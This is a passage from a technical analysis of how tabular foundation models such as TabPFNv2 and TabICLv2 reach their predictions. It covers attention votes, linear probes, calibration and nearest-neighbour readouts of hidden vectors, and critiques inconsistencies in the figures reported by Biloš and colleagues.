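| balance-scale | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| breast_cancer | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| credit-g | 0.95 | −0.43 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| diabetes | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.98 | −0.40 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| mfeat-zernike | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| **Mean of all ten datasets** | **0.93** | **0.41** | **0.75** | **0.91** | **0.19** | **0.86** | |

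The correlations run from −0.62, for head 4 on the liver-patient dataset ilpd, to 0.99, for head 0 on iris. Biloš and colleagues write that the heads lie within 0.05 to 0.10 of their mean, but their own table contradicts this on all ten datasets. Heads 0, 3 and 5 each follow the model's output closely, head 2 does so less well, and heads 1 and 4 often do not follow it at all. This is a more accurate description than their conclusion that no single head dominates. Head 0 has the highest correlation on eight of the ten datasets, and removing it lowers accuracy by 3.1 points on average, the most of any layer-9 head.

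The averaged vote can still be very good when one or two heads correlate negatively, because correlation doesn't measure how much a vote varies. For example, suppose one head's votes for class A are 0.9 on one query row and 0.1 on another, while a second head's are 0.45 and 0.55. The second head ranks the two rows in the opposite order, so its correlation with the first is −1. But the averages are 0.675 and 0.325, which are in the same order as the first head's votes.

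A negative correlation means that the head tends to attend less to rows of a class when the model gives that class a higher probability. The head may still support the prediction, because its contribution also depends on its values and on the matrix that writes its output back into the hidden vector. These could turn attention to healthy patients into evidence of illness. The vote formula cannot represent this because it always counts attention to a class as support for that class.

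On mfeat-zernike, head 0 alone reaches 0.82, while the average over all six heads reaches 0.71. Some of the poor match on this ten-class dataset therefore comes from weighting all heads equally, rather than from missing information in the layer-9 attention. Head 0 alone also does slightly better than the average on balance-scale and breast_cancer, and slightly worse on credit-g and diabetes. Mfeat-zernike is the only ten-class dataset in the head-by-head analysis, so it is unclear how much of the general decline with class count this explains. A rule that used only the best heads, or gave them more weight, might match the model better, but one would have to choose the weights on some tables and test them on others.

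### Ranking, class choice and probabilities

The vote is much less well calibrated than the model. The averages over the 49 datasets are:

| Measure | Native output | Layer-9 vote |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.854 | 0.804 |
| Macro precision | 0.806 | 0.750 |
| Macro recall | 0.786 | 0.724 |
| ECE | 0.043 | 0.201 |
| Log loss (NLL) | 0.329 | 0.625 |

Macro recall is the share of each class's rows that a predictor labels correctly, averaged over classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones. It falls by 6.2 points, slightly more than accuracy does, so the vote may reduce performance slightly more on rare classes.

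The vote's expected calibration error (ECE) is nearly five times the model's, and its log loss is almost twice as high. Resampling the datasets gives 95% intervals of 0.036 to 0.051 for the model's ECE and 0.176 to 0.228 for the vote's, so the difference does not depend on a few unusual tables. The log losses correspond to a geometric mean probability on the true labels of about 0.72 for the model and 0.54 for the vote.

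Biloš and colleagues do not report whether the vote is overconfident or underconfident, but it must be underconfident on at least some predictions. If it were overconfident in every bin, its ECE would equal its mean confidence minus its accuracy. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so the ECE could be at most 1 − 0.804 = 0.196, but it is 0.201. If the vote were underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence would be only about 0.60.

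Stretching the probabilities would correct a vote that was underconfident in the same way on every table, but the right amount of stretching might differ between tables.

Anyone who can compute the vote also has the model's own probabilities, so the main use of the vote is to explain them. It works well for explaining a ranking on a two-class table. On credit-g, where the task is to separate good and bad credit risks, the Spearman correlation is 0.98. A bank could reasonably use the attention weights to see why the model ranks one applicant above another. The vote can also help explain the choice of class when there are few classes, if the user first checks that the vote and the model agree on that row. It does not explain why the model gives a probability of 0.9 rather than 0.6, and it is not a substitute for the model's probability when a decision depends on a threshold.

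### How many rows carry the vote

An explanation by neighbours is most useful if only a few rows have most of the weight. Biloš and colleagues report that the largest attention weight at layer 9 averages 0.925. It is between 0.89 and 0.97 on half the datasets, and below 0.80 on only two. Layer 9 has the sharpest attention of any layer on all 49 datasets. Taken literally, these weights would mean that a single context row determines almost every prediction, so a doctor would need to look up only one earlier patient.

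But the entropy that they report for the same layer does not fit. Entropy measures how widely the weights spread:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\ln\alpha_i$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when one row has all the weight and $\ln n$ when every row has the same weight. The quantity $e^H$ is the number of equally weighted rows that would have the same entropy. The mean entropy is 3.126 at layer 0, equivalent to about 23 rows, and 1.756 at layer 9, equivalent to about six.

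With a top weight of 0.925, the entropy is highest if the remaining 0.075 is spread evenly over all the other rows. The largest context in the benchmark has 1,600 rows, so the highest possible value is

$$-0.925\ln 0.925-0.075\ln\frac{0.075}{1599}\approx 0.82$$

This is less than half the reported 1.756. Variation between datasets cannot explain the difference, because the maximum entropy is a concave function of the top weight. If the top weight averages 0.925, the entropy cannot average more than 0.82.

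Biloš and colleagues must therefore have aggregated the two numbers differently. For instance, they might have taken the top weight from the sharpest head and averaged the entropy over all heads. Conversely, with a mean entropy of 1.756, the mean top weight can be at most about 0.83, and only if the rest of the attention is spread evenly over the whole table.

Sharp heads can also produce a spread-out vote if they focus on different rows, as in the earlier worked example. If each of TabPFNv2's six heads put 0.925 of its weight on a different row, each of those rows would get only about 0.15 of the vote from its own head. The calibration results suggest that the averaged weights are less concentrated than 0.925 on one row. If one row had that much of the vote, the vote's confidence would be at least 0.925, leaving little room for underconfidence.

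So the figure of 0.925 is not evidence that one neighbour explains a prediction. The entropy is consistent with a handful of rows, as Biloš and colleagues put it, but it too may describe single heads rather than the averaged vote. To list the rows behind a prediction, one would need to average the six heads first and then count how many rows make up, say, 90% of the weight.

### Longer contexts

Attention tends to spread out as a table grows, so the vote might match the model's predictions less well with more context rows. Biloš and colleagues tested this on six datasets with more than 1,500 rows. They held out 200 rows as queries, drew 1,000 and then 1,500 context rows from the rest, and repeated this with five seeds. The table gives the share of query rows on which the vote and the model pick the same class.

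| Dataset | 1,000 context rows | 1,500 context rows |
|---|---|---|
| Is-this-a-good-customer | 0.996 | 0.986 |
| car | 0.953 | 0.970 |
| mfeat-fourier | 0.789 | 0.788 |
| mfeat-morphological | 0.753 | 0.816 |
| red_wine | 0.803 | 0.798 (1,399 rows) |
| steel-plates-fault | 0.728 | 0.745 |

The mean agreement is 0.84 with 1,000 rows. For the larger contexts, Biloš and colleagues give a mean of 0.86, but the six values in the table average 0.85. Their figure matches the average without red_wine, which had too few rows for the full 1,500. By either average, agreement does not fall with the larger contexts, and the only large change is an increase on mfeat-morphological.

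Agreement varies much more between datasets than with context size. The near-perfect agreement on the customer dataset is weak evidence, since most of its rows belong to one class. Agreement is lowest on steel-plates-fault. Biloš and colleagues list this dataset as having two classes, which would make it a striking exception to the trend with class count. Elsewhere they treat it as a seven-class task, which would make the low agreement less surprising.

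The larger contexts have only one and a half times as many rows as the smaller ones. Under plain softmax, if the extra rows resembled the existing ones, the weight on each row would fall by about a third, but each class's share of the vote would stay roughly the same. The check therefore makes it unlikely that the match depends on a particular context size within this range, but it gives little indication of what happens with ten thousand rows, where attention could spread far more thinly.

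## Why the vote matches only from layer 9

The layer-9 vote follows TabPFNv2's output fairly closely, while the same formula fails at every earlier layer. The model may compute the class only at layer 9, or earlier layers may already encode it in a form that the vote doesn't capture. The difference matters when explaining a prediction by its neighbours, because if the model has already computed the class by layer 7, the rows it attends to at layer 9 might reflect that result rather than cause it.

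### What linear probes find

When the task is to tell classes apart, a linear probe takes a hidden vector $h$ from one layer and picks the class

$$\hat y=\arg\max_c\; w_c\cdot h$$

where logistic regression chooses a weight vector $w_c$ for each class. High accuracy means that flat boundaries separate the classes at that layer. Low accuracy is harder to interpret. The layer may contain nothing about the class, or it may contain the information in a form that this probe, with these training rows, cannot use.

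Biloš and colleagues trained a separate probe for every dataset, layer and random seed. The table gives the mean accuracy over the 49 classification datasets, in percent.

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39.4 | 30.7 | 32.0 | 28.7 | 44.6 | 52.2 | 44.5 | 46.0 | 47.0 | 46.7 | **78.0** | 79.8 | 60.2 |

Accuracy rises by 31 points between layers 8 and 9, where the vote's correlation also jumps. Accuracy rises slightly at layer 10, then falls by 20 points at layer 11.

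To check whether the jump depends on how they fitted the probe, Biloš and colleagues repeated the experiment on 45 datasets, varying the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights) by a factor of 10,000. The jump stayed between 29 and 32 points, and the fall after layer 10 stayed at roughly 17 to 18 points.

### Probes that do worse than guessing

Up to layer 8, the probe's accuracy is mostly below chance, though Biloš and colleagues describe it as near chance. Always guessing the most common class would be right 49.9% of the time on average, and only layer 4 beats that among these layers. At layer 2, the probe is right 28.7% of the time. It more likely learned a pattern in its training rows that leads to wrong predictions on the test rows than overfitted. Overfitting could push accuracy below that of a constant guess, but a stronger penalty should then help a lot, and at layer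 2 the strongest penalty raised accuracy only from 27.5% to 30.6%.

The labels could easily supply such a pattern, because only the context rows' label cells contain labels from the start. A probe trained on context rows can get a perfect training score by reading those labels, but this doesn't help on query rows until the model has written something similar into their label cells.

Biloš and colleagues say in their main text that they trained the probes on context rows and tested them on query rows, which would create this problem. Their appendix instead describes training on 80% of the context rows and testing on the other 20%. The numbers fit the main text better, because a probe on the label cells should do very well in the earliest layers if the test rows contained their own labels.

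Their measurements of the hidden vectors' geometry also support this reading. The effective rank, which measures how many directions the vectors spread over, is zero at the input. The vectors there must all have been identical, just as the query rows' label cells are identical before the first block. A probe has to assign identical vectors to the same class, so its 39% accuracy at the input is probably the share of rows that belong to whichever class it picked.

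If this is right, the jump at layer 9 means a query row's label cell begins to resemble the label cells of context rows in the same class. A vote would have this effect, because row attention at layer 9 adds to the query's label cell a weighted average of vectors computed from the context rows' label cells. If most of the weight is on rows of class A, the query's cell should begin to resemble a class A cell. The jump is therefore good evidence that the model writes the class in a label-like form at layer 9, but poor evidence that the class was missing before.

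A probe trained on query rows avoids the problem. Balef and colleagues trained their probes this way in *Is One Layer Enough?* because the context rows' vectors contain label information.

### Why the last layer is harder to read than layer 10

The final vectors still contain the information needed for the prediction despite the fall to 60% at layer 11, because the model's output head reaches 85% from them. The head is a small two-layer nonlinear network, so a linear probe might be too weak to replace it.

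Biloš and colleagues tested this by fitting new heads to the final vectors. On 42 datasets, a linear head reached 58.2%, and adding a hidden layer raised this only to 59.8%, still about 25 points below the model. They also tried larger networks on ten datasets, where the extra capacity hurt accuracy. The linear head did best there, at 71.9%, and a network with four hidden layers reached only 58.7%.

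They conclude from this that the final vectors contain no nonlinear class structure beyond what a linear head recovers. That conclusion is too strong, because the model's own head recovers more. On the digit dataset mfeat-factors, the best new head was right 76% of the time and the model 96%. The new heads learned from a single table, while the original head learned from millions of synthetic ones, so the experiment shows only how much one can learn about the final vectors from one table's labels.

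Context rows may also be especially poor training data for the probe at layer 11. The output head doesn't use their final vectors, so pretraining did not directly push them to stay similar to the query rows' vectors. Row attention in the last block does use the context rows' layer-10 vectors. A probe trained on context rows could therefore transfer well to query rows at layer 10 and badly at layer 11. This explanation is based on the architecture, and training the layer-11 probe on query rows could test it.

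This can't be the full explanation for models that predict numbers. Gupta and colleagues trained probes on vectors from test rows in regression tasks, and those probes also did worse at the last layer. The regression version of TabPFNv2 chooses among up to 5,000 bins of possible values, so its final vectors may represent a number as a choice of bin, which a linear probe for the number itself would read poorly.

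### Frozen and retrained probes

Biloš and colleagues also used probes to study what happens when they switch off part of the network. They trained a "frozen" probe on the intact model and applied it unchanged to the damaged one, and they trained a "retrained" probe on the damaged model's vectors. If the frozen probe fails but the retrained one works, the information is still there but in different coordinates. If both fail, the information is missing or no longer linearly readable.

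The frozen probes gave these accuracies over the 49 datasets:

| Layer of the probe | Intact model | Without block 0 | Without block 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.470 | 0.313 | 0.470 |
| 9 | 0.780 | 0.404 | 0.451 |
| 10 | 0.798 | 0.499 | 0.496 |
| 11 | 0.602 | 0.321 | 0.515 |

At layer 9, removing block 0 causes a 38-point drop, and removing block 9 causes a 33-point drop. Biloš and colleagues suggest that this is because block 0 sets up the coordinates that the rest of the network relies on, while block 9 writes the class structure that the readout uses.

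This account also needs the retrained probes. For TabPFNv2, Biloš and colleagues report results from these probes on only eleven datasets, where they switched off one MLP at a time. With every MLP in place, the retrained probe was 90.7% accurate. The table shows how much accuracy it lost with one MLP switched off, rounded to whole percentage points.

| Block whose MLP is off | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
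|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in points | 48 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

Without block 9's MLP, the retrained probe loses only 6 points, whereas the frozen probe lost 33 when block 9 was off. A change of coordinates would produce this pattern. Without block 0's MLP, even the retrained probe does very badly, which suggests that the class information never reaches layer 9 in a linearly readable form.

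Biloš and colleagues say that a retrained probe still recovers labels above chance without block 0, with 42.6% accuracy. Always guessing the same class would score nearly 38% on these eleven datasets if all their classes were equally common. Some of the datasets are unbalanced, so always guessing the most common class would score higher than that, which means little of the signal is left. TabICLv2 gives a much clearer example of changed coordinates. When Biloš and colleagues switched off the last block of its column-processing stage, a frozen probe lost 26 points and a retrained one lost 6.

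This comparison deserves some caution because the frozen and retrained results come from different sets of datasets, and possibly from different interventions. Biloš and colleagues describe the frozen-probe knockout as removing a block in one place, and as skipping the MLP of block 0 in another. If they removed all of block 9, the vectors at layer 9 would be those from layer 8. A fall to 45.1% would then be almost inevitable, since a probe trained on layer 8 gets only 46.7%.

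Biloš and colleagues say that they read the retrained probes at layer 9, but they also report losses of 1.5 and 2.9 points from switching off an MLP in block 10 or 11. Those blocks come after layer 9, so switching off their MLPs could not affect probes read there. Either the probes were read at a later layer or differences of this size are noise.

The data indicate that the later computation depends heavily on block 0, and that block 9 makes the class readable to a probe trained on the intact model. Block 0 might matter because it sets the coordinates, or because it starts the exchange of information that everything else builds on. The losses of 20 points for blocks 5 and 6 suggest that much of what becomes readable at layer 9 also depends on computation in the middle of the network, although these losses vary widely between datasets, with standard deviations of 16 and 20 points.

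### What layer-9 attention follows

A vote also needs a measure of similarity to determine which context rows get the weight. Biloš and colleagues tested what this similarity depends on by predicting each query row's layer-9 attention weights from its distances to the context rows. They report $R^2$, the share of the variance in the weights that a predictor explains.

| Predictor | Mean $R^2$ | Lowest dataset | Highest dataset | Datasets above 0.5 |
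|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in the raw columns | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 2 of 49 |
| Distance between layer-8 hidden vectors | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 21 of 49 |
| Four measures together | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 35 of 49 |

The combination adds cosine similarity and the sum of absolute differences to the distances in the first two rows. Elsewhere, Biloš and colleagues describe the same result as a learned bilinear similarity between layer-8 vectors, which would be a different, more flexible predictor. The description with four measures is more specific and probably correct.

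The rank correlation between closeness in the raw columns and attention is positive on 45 of the 49 datasets, with a median of 0.32. But the model's hidden vectors predict its attention more than twice as well on average. Layers 0 to 8 therefore build much of the similarity that layer 9 uses to weight the rows. A patient's nearest neighbours in the original blood values would often be different from the patients the model attends to.

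Plain distance counts every column, including those unrelated to the label. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, show how earlier layers might correct for this. They gave TabPFN a synthetic two-class table with 1,500 training rows, two informative columns and six random ones, and recorded the attention between columns at four depths. At layer 3, most of the attention went to the label. At layers 6 and 9, it spread across the features and then began to concentrate on the informative ones. By layer 12, most of it was on the informative features. The hidden vectors of informative and random features were mixed at layer 3 and clearly separate at layer 12.

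If rows' hidden vectors depend mainly on the informative columns, the noise will have little effect on the distances between those vectors. But Hu and Ghelichi mapped attention between columns, whereas the vote uses attention between rows. They also averaged their maps over rows and heads, and covered only four layers. The maps make a learned similarity plausible, but they don't test the vote or show where a jump occurs.

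The 40% of variance that the four measures leave unexplained may overstate how far attention departs from similarity. Softmax makes each weight an exponential function of its score. When attention is sharp, a few rows have large weights and the rest have weights close to zero, so a linear function of distance fits badly even if the weights depend on distance alone. Predicting the logarithm of each weight from the squared distance would be a fairer test, because for a Gaussian kernel the log weight is exactly linear in squared distance.

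It is harder to say why two rows are close at layer 8. They may have similar features, or the model may already have a provisional class for the query row, and the context row may be close because it has that label. In the second case, attention would pick out rows that match the provisional class, rather than the rows that led the model to it.

The $R^2$ values can't distinguish between these possibilities. One way to test them would be to check whether, among context rows with the same label, those most similar to the query in the relevant features get the most attention. Biloš and colleagues report a related analysis for TabICLv2 but not for TabPFNv2.

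### Evidence that the answer exists earlier

Other researchers have studied more directly whether the model could have a provisional class before layer 9. Gupta and colleagues looked at simple arithmetic, where they knew what the model had to compute. A linear probe on the label cell could recover the answer to $a\cdot b+c$ very accurately by layer 5. When they applied the model's own output head to the vectors from each layer, a technique called the logit lens, it gave the right answer only from about layer 7 or 8. So the probe could recover the answer two or three layers before the output head could.

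The probe's success at layer 5 doesn't prove that the model had finished the calculation by then. The inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ and the product $a\cdot b$ were already readable from the label cell, and a linear probe can add the product to $c$ by itself.

In the same study, Gupta and colleagues trained probes to recover the coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from tables in which the target was $\alpha x+\beta y$. When they ran the model separately on many tables and pooled the hidden vectors, the probe failed even on its training data. When they combined the tables into one, with an extra column indicating which coefficients applied, the probe succeeded, and its performance rose sharply at layer 6. They suspect that this probe recognised which group a row came from rather than decoding the coefficients. Either way, the model does not seem to store a coefficient in the same form for every table,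 so a rule that works within one table may fail on vectors from another.

On real classification data, an answer also appears before the late layers. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2025), in *Towards Understanding Layer Contributions in Tabular In-Context Learning Models*, studied TabPFNv2, its predecessor TabPFNv1 and the first TabICL on 15 two-class datasets. They moved half of the training rows into the query set, hid their labels from the model, and trained probes on these rows. A probe trained at one layer usually worked well on later layers but not on earlier ones, and this asymmetry was especially strong in TabPFNv2. Later layers therefore keep the information in earlier ones and add to it.

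When Balef and colleagues stopped the models early and applied the original output head, TabPFNv1 and TabICL lost little performance, but TabPFNv2 needed a separately trained head at each layer. This fits the logit-lens result and suggests that the gap between computing an answer and converting it to the form the output head requires is larger in TabPFNv2 than in the other two models.

The follow-up, *Is One Layer Enough?*, extended the comparison to six models and 49 two-class datasets. Balef and colleagues trained a separate head for each layer on synthetic tables, using the same architecture as the original head. These heads predicted well even from early layers, whereas the original head's predictions improved later and abruptly. Balef and colleagues also measured how much farther apart, on average, rows in different classes were than rows in the same class. In TabPFNv2, this gap jumped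 at layer 5. Across the models, it grew slightly later in the label cells than in the feature cells. A probe that reads only the label cell could therefore miss class information already in the rest of the row.

Part of the disagreement about timing comes from the papers using different scores. Balef and colleagues mostly report ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random row of one class above a random row of the other. Biloš and colleagues report accuracy, which also depends on where the boundary between classes lies. In the later half of the network, the original head could rank rows about as well as the new heads, but its balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over classes) stayed much lower and then jumped. Accuracy can therefore jump late even when the ranking has been good for several layers.

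These results are compatible with the jump at layer 9 if much of the separation between classes happens in the middle layers and layer 9 then puts the result into the label cell in a form that a linear rule can use. Several methods point to roughly the same middle layers. Gupta and colleagues found the answer at layer 5 and the coefficients at layer 6, the gap between classes widened at layer 5, and the MLPs of blocks 5 and 6 were the most important after block 0 in the retrained-probe experiment. The papers may number layers differently, so these layer numbers could be off by one. Even so, TabPFNv2 probably has some information about the class before layer 9. We can't tell from this evidence whether the attention at layer 9 corrects the earlier answer or mostly repeats it.

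### How fixed the layers' roles are

If each layer had a fixed function, skipping it should do lasting damage. The two studies by Balef and colleagues differ somewhat on whether it does. In 2025, they found that several middle layers of TabPFNv2 were essential, and that swapping two of them caused a large loss. In 2026, they found that skipping a middle or late layer usually did little damage because the layers after it compensated. This self-repair was especially clear in TabPFNv2. The 2026 study added 34 datasets with at most 500 rows each, which were less sensitive to such changes than the larger datasets. This may explain some of the difference. Both studies found that early layers mattered most.

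The frozen probes show a similar recovery. Removing block 9 lowers their accuracy by 33 points at layer 9 but by only 9 points at layer 11. The drop is smaller at layer 11 partly because that probe does poorly even in the intact model, but the two remaining blocks may also perform part of block 9's computation.

*Is One Layer Enough?* reports an experiment on a small model that resembles TabPFNv2. Balef and colleagues trained one version with six different blocks and another that ran one block six times. The second version performed almost as well with a fifth of the parameters, while one block run only once did clearly worse. In a model of this size, the number of steps seems to matter more than having different weights at each step. If that holds for larger models, the layer at which a vote starts to match the model's predictions could depend on how a particular network happened to train.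 Anyone using the vote with the 24-block TabPFN-2.5 would have to search for the right layer again.

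## Nearest-neighbour and class-mean rules on hidden vectors

The layer-9 vote uses TabPFNv2's attention weights to measure similarity. A simpler description would be that a model places similar rows close together and gives a query row the label of its neighbours. One can test part of this without looking inside the model, by checking whether its predictions depend on the context rows as a nearest-neighbour classifier's would.

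### Tests from the outside

In *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025, first published in 2024), McCarter ran such tests on the first TabPFN. In one test, each class had a single training point in a plane. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier would divide the plane into cells, each containing the locations closest to one training point. A single pass of TabPFN instead produced scattered regions that made little sense. When McCarter averaged 32 passes with the columns and class labels in different orders, the predictions came much closer to the cells, particularly for randomly spaced points. McCarter concluded that TabPFN without this averaging had not learned nearest-neighbour classification.

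The test does not distinguish between the readout rules. When each class has only one row, that row is also the class mean, so the nearest-neighbour and prototype rules give the same answer. An attention vote would also give that answer if attention fell with distance.

Another test used a single column, with a red point at −1 and a green point at +1. For a vote with Gaussian weights, the log-odds of green at position $x$ are

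$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{green}}}{p_{\text{red}}}=\frac{(x+1)^2-(x-1)^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{2x}{\sigma^2}$$

so the vote becomes ever more certain of green to the right of the green point. TabPFN became less certain there. McCarter tried other similarity functions inside a softmax, and no simple function of the dot product or the distance reproduced the curve exactly. One over the square root of the distance came fairly close.

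McCarter then duplicated only the red point. This made red more likely for negative $x$, as expected, but less likely for positive $x$. A plain vote on the raw column with a fixed similarity could not produce that decrease, because extra copies of a red row would add weight to red everywhere.

The results for TabPFNv2 were even bumpier, but it did well on a task where nearest-neighbour prediction fails. Each row consisted of zeros and ones, and the label was whether the number of ones was odd, so changing any single entry changes the label. With ten columns, if the context contained every possible row except the one being predicted, the ten closest rows would all have the wrong label. Given only 127 of the 1,024 possible rows, an ensemble of TabPFNv2 passes predicted the label with more than 99% accuracy. The model can't have been using nearest neighbours on the raw columns, although it may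 have compared rows after transforming them.

On ordinary tables, nearest neighbours on the raw columns match the models' predictions much more often. With $k=5$, they give the same class as TabICLv2 on 82% of query rows and the same class as TabPFNv2 on 81%. A rule that uses a model's hidden vectors should match the model more often than this to be useful.

### Rules on hidden vectors

Let $h$ be the query row's hidden vector at some layer and $h_i$ the vector of context row $i$ at the same layer. Two common measures of closeness are the Euclidean distance and the cosine similarity:

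$$d(h,h_i)=\|h-h_i\|,\qquad \cos(h,h_i)=\frac{h\cdot h_i}{\|h\|\,\|h_i\|}$$

The kNN rule takes the set $N_k(h)$ of the $k$ context rows with the smallest distance, or the largest cosine, and counts their labels. The prototype rule first averages the vectors of the $n_c$ context rows in each class $c$:

$$p_{\text{kNN}}(c)=\frac1k\sum_{i\in N_k(h)}\mathbf 1\{y_i=c\},\qquad \mu_c=\frac1{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}h_i,\qquad p_{\text{proto}}(c)=\frac{e^{-d(h,\mu_c)}}{\sum_{c'}e^{-d(h,\mu_{c'})}}$$

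With Euclidean distance, the prototype rule is a restricted linear classifier. Expanding the square gives $\|h-\mu_c\|^2=\|h\|^2-2\mu_c\cdot h+\|\mu_c\|^2$, where $\|h\|^2$ is the same for every class. The rule therefore picks the class with the largest $\mu_c\cdot h-\tfrac12\|\mu_c\|^2$, and the boundary between two classes is flat and halfway between their means. The kNN rule can have curved boundaries, so it can also work when a class forms several separate clusters.

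### Two figures for TabPFNv2

Biloš and colleagues report how often kNN on TabPFNv2's hidden vectors picks the class the model predicts, but they give two very different results for layer 9.

| Vectors and measure | $k=1$ | $k=3$ | $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw columns, Euclidean | 0.781 | 0.801 | 0.813 |
| Layer 9, cosine | 0.540 | 0.556 | 0.562 |
| Layer 9, Euclidean, in one table | 0.540 | 0.556 | 0.561 |
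| Layer 9, Euclidean, in another table | 0.768 | 0.772 | 0.774 |
| Layer 11, Euclidean | 0.528 | 0.554 | 0.561 |

Both tables cover the same 49 datasets. They use different numbers of seeds, but that can't explain a gap of more than 20 points, especially since their layer 11 results are identical and their raw-column results differ by at most 0.002.

The higher layer-9 figure is more plausible. Linear probes are right on 78% of rows at layer 9 and only 60% at layer 11, so nearest neighbours should do much better at layer 9 too. Yet the lower layer-9 figures are almost the same as those for layer 11. Biloš and colleagues' main text attributes an agreement of "about half" to the final layer, so the lower figures may be final-layer results mislabelled as layer 9. If so, the cosine result, which they report only once for layer 9, is probably too low as well.

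Even the higher figure is below the 81% for raw columns and the 87% for the attention vote. Counting the nearest rows in TabPFNv2's hidden space therefore describes the model poorly, though the agreement at layer 9 is probably better than "about half".

Biloš and colleagues also tried more flexible measures at layer 9. Mahalanobis distance, which rescales each direction by how much the vectors vary along it, agreed with the model on only 41% of rows. It requires estimating how 192 numbers vary together, often from a few hundred rows. A linear map trained to bring rows of the same class together reached 74%. A soft kNN rule agreed most often, on 84% of rows using Euclidean distance and 81% using cosine. It gives closer rows more weight, and a fitted temperature sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

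The soft rule is thus within four points of the attention vote, so distances at layer 9 contain much of the information that the vote uses. The soft rule's result also supports the higher kNN figure. Raising $k$ from 1 to 10 adds less than one point to that figure, so softening the vote more plausibly added 6 points than 28. Biloš and colleagues do not say which data they used to fit the temperature. If they used the model's own predictions on the query rows, 84% would be too high.

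### How attention can choose different neighbours

A model can vote with its attention without being a nearest-neighbour classifier in its own hidden space. Attention compares two rows only after one learned matrix, $W_Q$, has transformed the query row's vector and another, $W_K$, the context row's. Leaving out the scaling, the score is

$$(W_Qh)\cdot(W_Kh_i)=h^\top M h_i,\qquad M=W_Q^\top W_K$$

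and $M$ can ignore some directions of the hidden space and emphasise others. For example, suppose hidden vectors have two entries and a head uses only the first.

| | Hidden vector | Distance to query | Cosine with query | Attention score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query row | (1, 1) | | | | |
| Context row 1 | (2, −2) | 3.16 | 0 | 2 | 0.82 |
| Context row 2 | (0.5, 1) | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.18 |

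Row 2 is much closer to the query by either measure, but row 1 gets 82% of the attention. The second entry might be irrelevant to the label, in which case ignoring it would be sensible.

In TabPFNv2, each head projects a 192-number vector down to 32 numbers, so its scores can't depend on most directions in that vector. The six heads have different matrices $M$, which need not be symmetric, so a head can match one property of the query row with a different property of a context row. Attention at layer 9 compares vectors before that attention step changes them, whereas kNN at layer 9 compares the block's output vectors.

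*TabR* (2023) describes a retrieval-based network for tables that drops the separate query map. It applies one map to both rows and scores them by how close the results are in Euclidean distance, so the highest-scoring rows are the nearest neighbours in that space. The change improved results on several datasets, and *TabR* argues that learning to align two different representations would have made training harder.

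In current models, the learned comparison seems to matter a great deal. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) adapted a model in which small modules rescale the query vectors, as they do in TabICLv2. Updating only these modules' 1.03 million parameters raised the model's Elo rating (a score based on head-to-head comparisons) by 26 points, compared with 25 points for updating all 58.3 million parameters. Rescaling the query vectors in a layer changes which context rows get the most attention in that layer, without changing the hidden vectors that enter it.

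### TabICLv2 matches gradually

TabICLv2 has one vector per row, and nearest-neighbour classification works well on these vectors almost from the start. The table gives results for cosine kNN with $k=5$ and the Euclidean prototype rule, averaged over the 49 datasets. The model's own accuracy is 0.864.

| In-context block | Input | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
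| kNN agreement with the model | | 0.887 | 0.891 | 0.900 | 0.908 | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.936 |
| kNN accuracy | | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.837 | 0.840 | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.857 |
| Prototype accuracy | 0.735 | 0.761 | 0.790 | 0.814 | 0.830 | 0.834 | 0.852 | 0.854 |

Agreement rises by about five points over eleven blocks, without a jump like the one at layer 9 in TabPFNv2. The rise has a few tiny dips, although Biloš and colleagues call it monotonic. The prototype rule starts much lower and gains 12 points from the input to the last block. This is likely because the early vectors already place rows near others of the same class, but each class is spread over several clusters or has an irregular shape, so its mean represents it badly. Later blocks would then pull each class together until its mean works almost as well as its individual rows.

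Balef and colleagues found something similar in the first TabICL, which lost less performance than most of the models they studied when they skipped an early in-context layer. They attribute this to the preparatory layers, which already produce informative row vectors.

kNN after the first block is about four points less accurate than the full model. That gap is substantial, since TabPFNv2 leads tuned gradient-boosted trees by only 2.6 points on the same benchmark. Biloš and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the in-context blocks, which hold about 95% of the parameters, add only marginal accuracy.

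At the last block, the prototype rule predicts the same class as TabICLv2 on 92.2% of rows, and kNN does so on 93.6%. TabPFNv2 agrees with TabICLv2 about as often, on 93.4% of rows, without access to any of its vectors. The prototype rule is only one percentage point less accurate than TabICLv2, yet the two disagree on nearly 8% of rows.

The prototype rule still matches TabICLv2's predictions on most rows in larger tables and in tables with many classes. On the six datasets that Biloš and colleagues used to test longer contexts, the two agree on 92% of rows at both context sizes. On the ten-class digit dataset mfeat-fourier, they agree on about 95%, whereas TabPFNv2's vote agrees with TabPFNv2's predictions on only 79%. The prototype rule's lowest agreement with TabICLv2 is 84%, on red_wine with 1,000 context rows.

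Biloš and colleagues choose the prototype rule to describe TabICLv2, although kNN on the same vectors agrees with the model slightly more often. Another advantage of kNN is that it explains a prediction using particular rows, such as the five patients nearest to a new patient.

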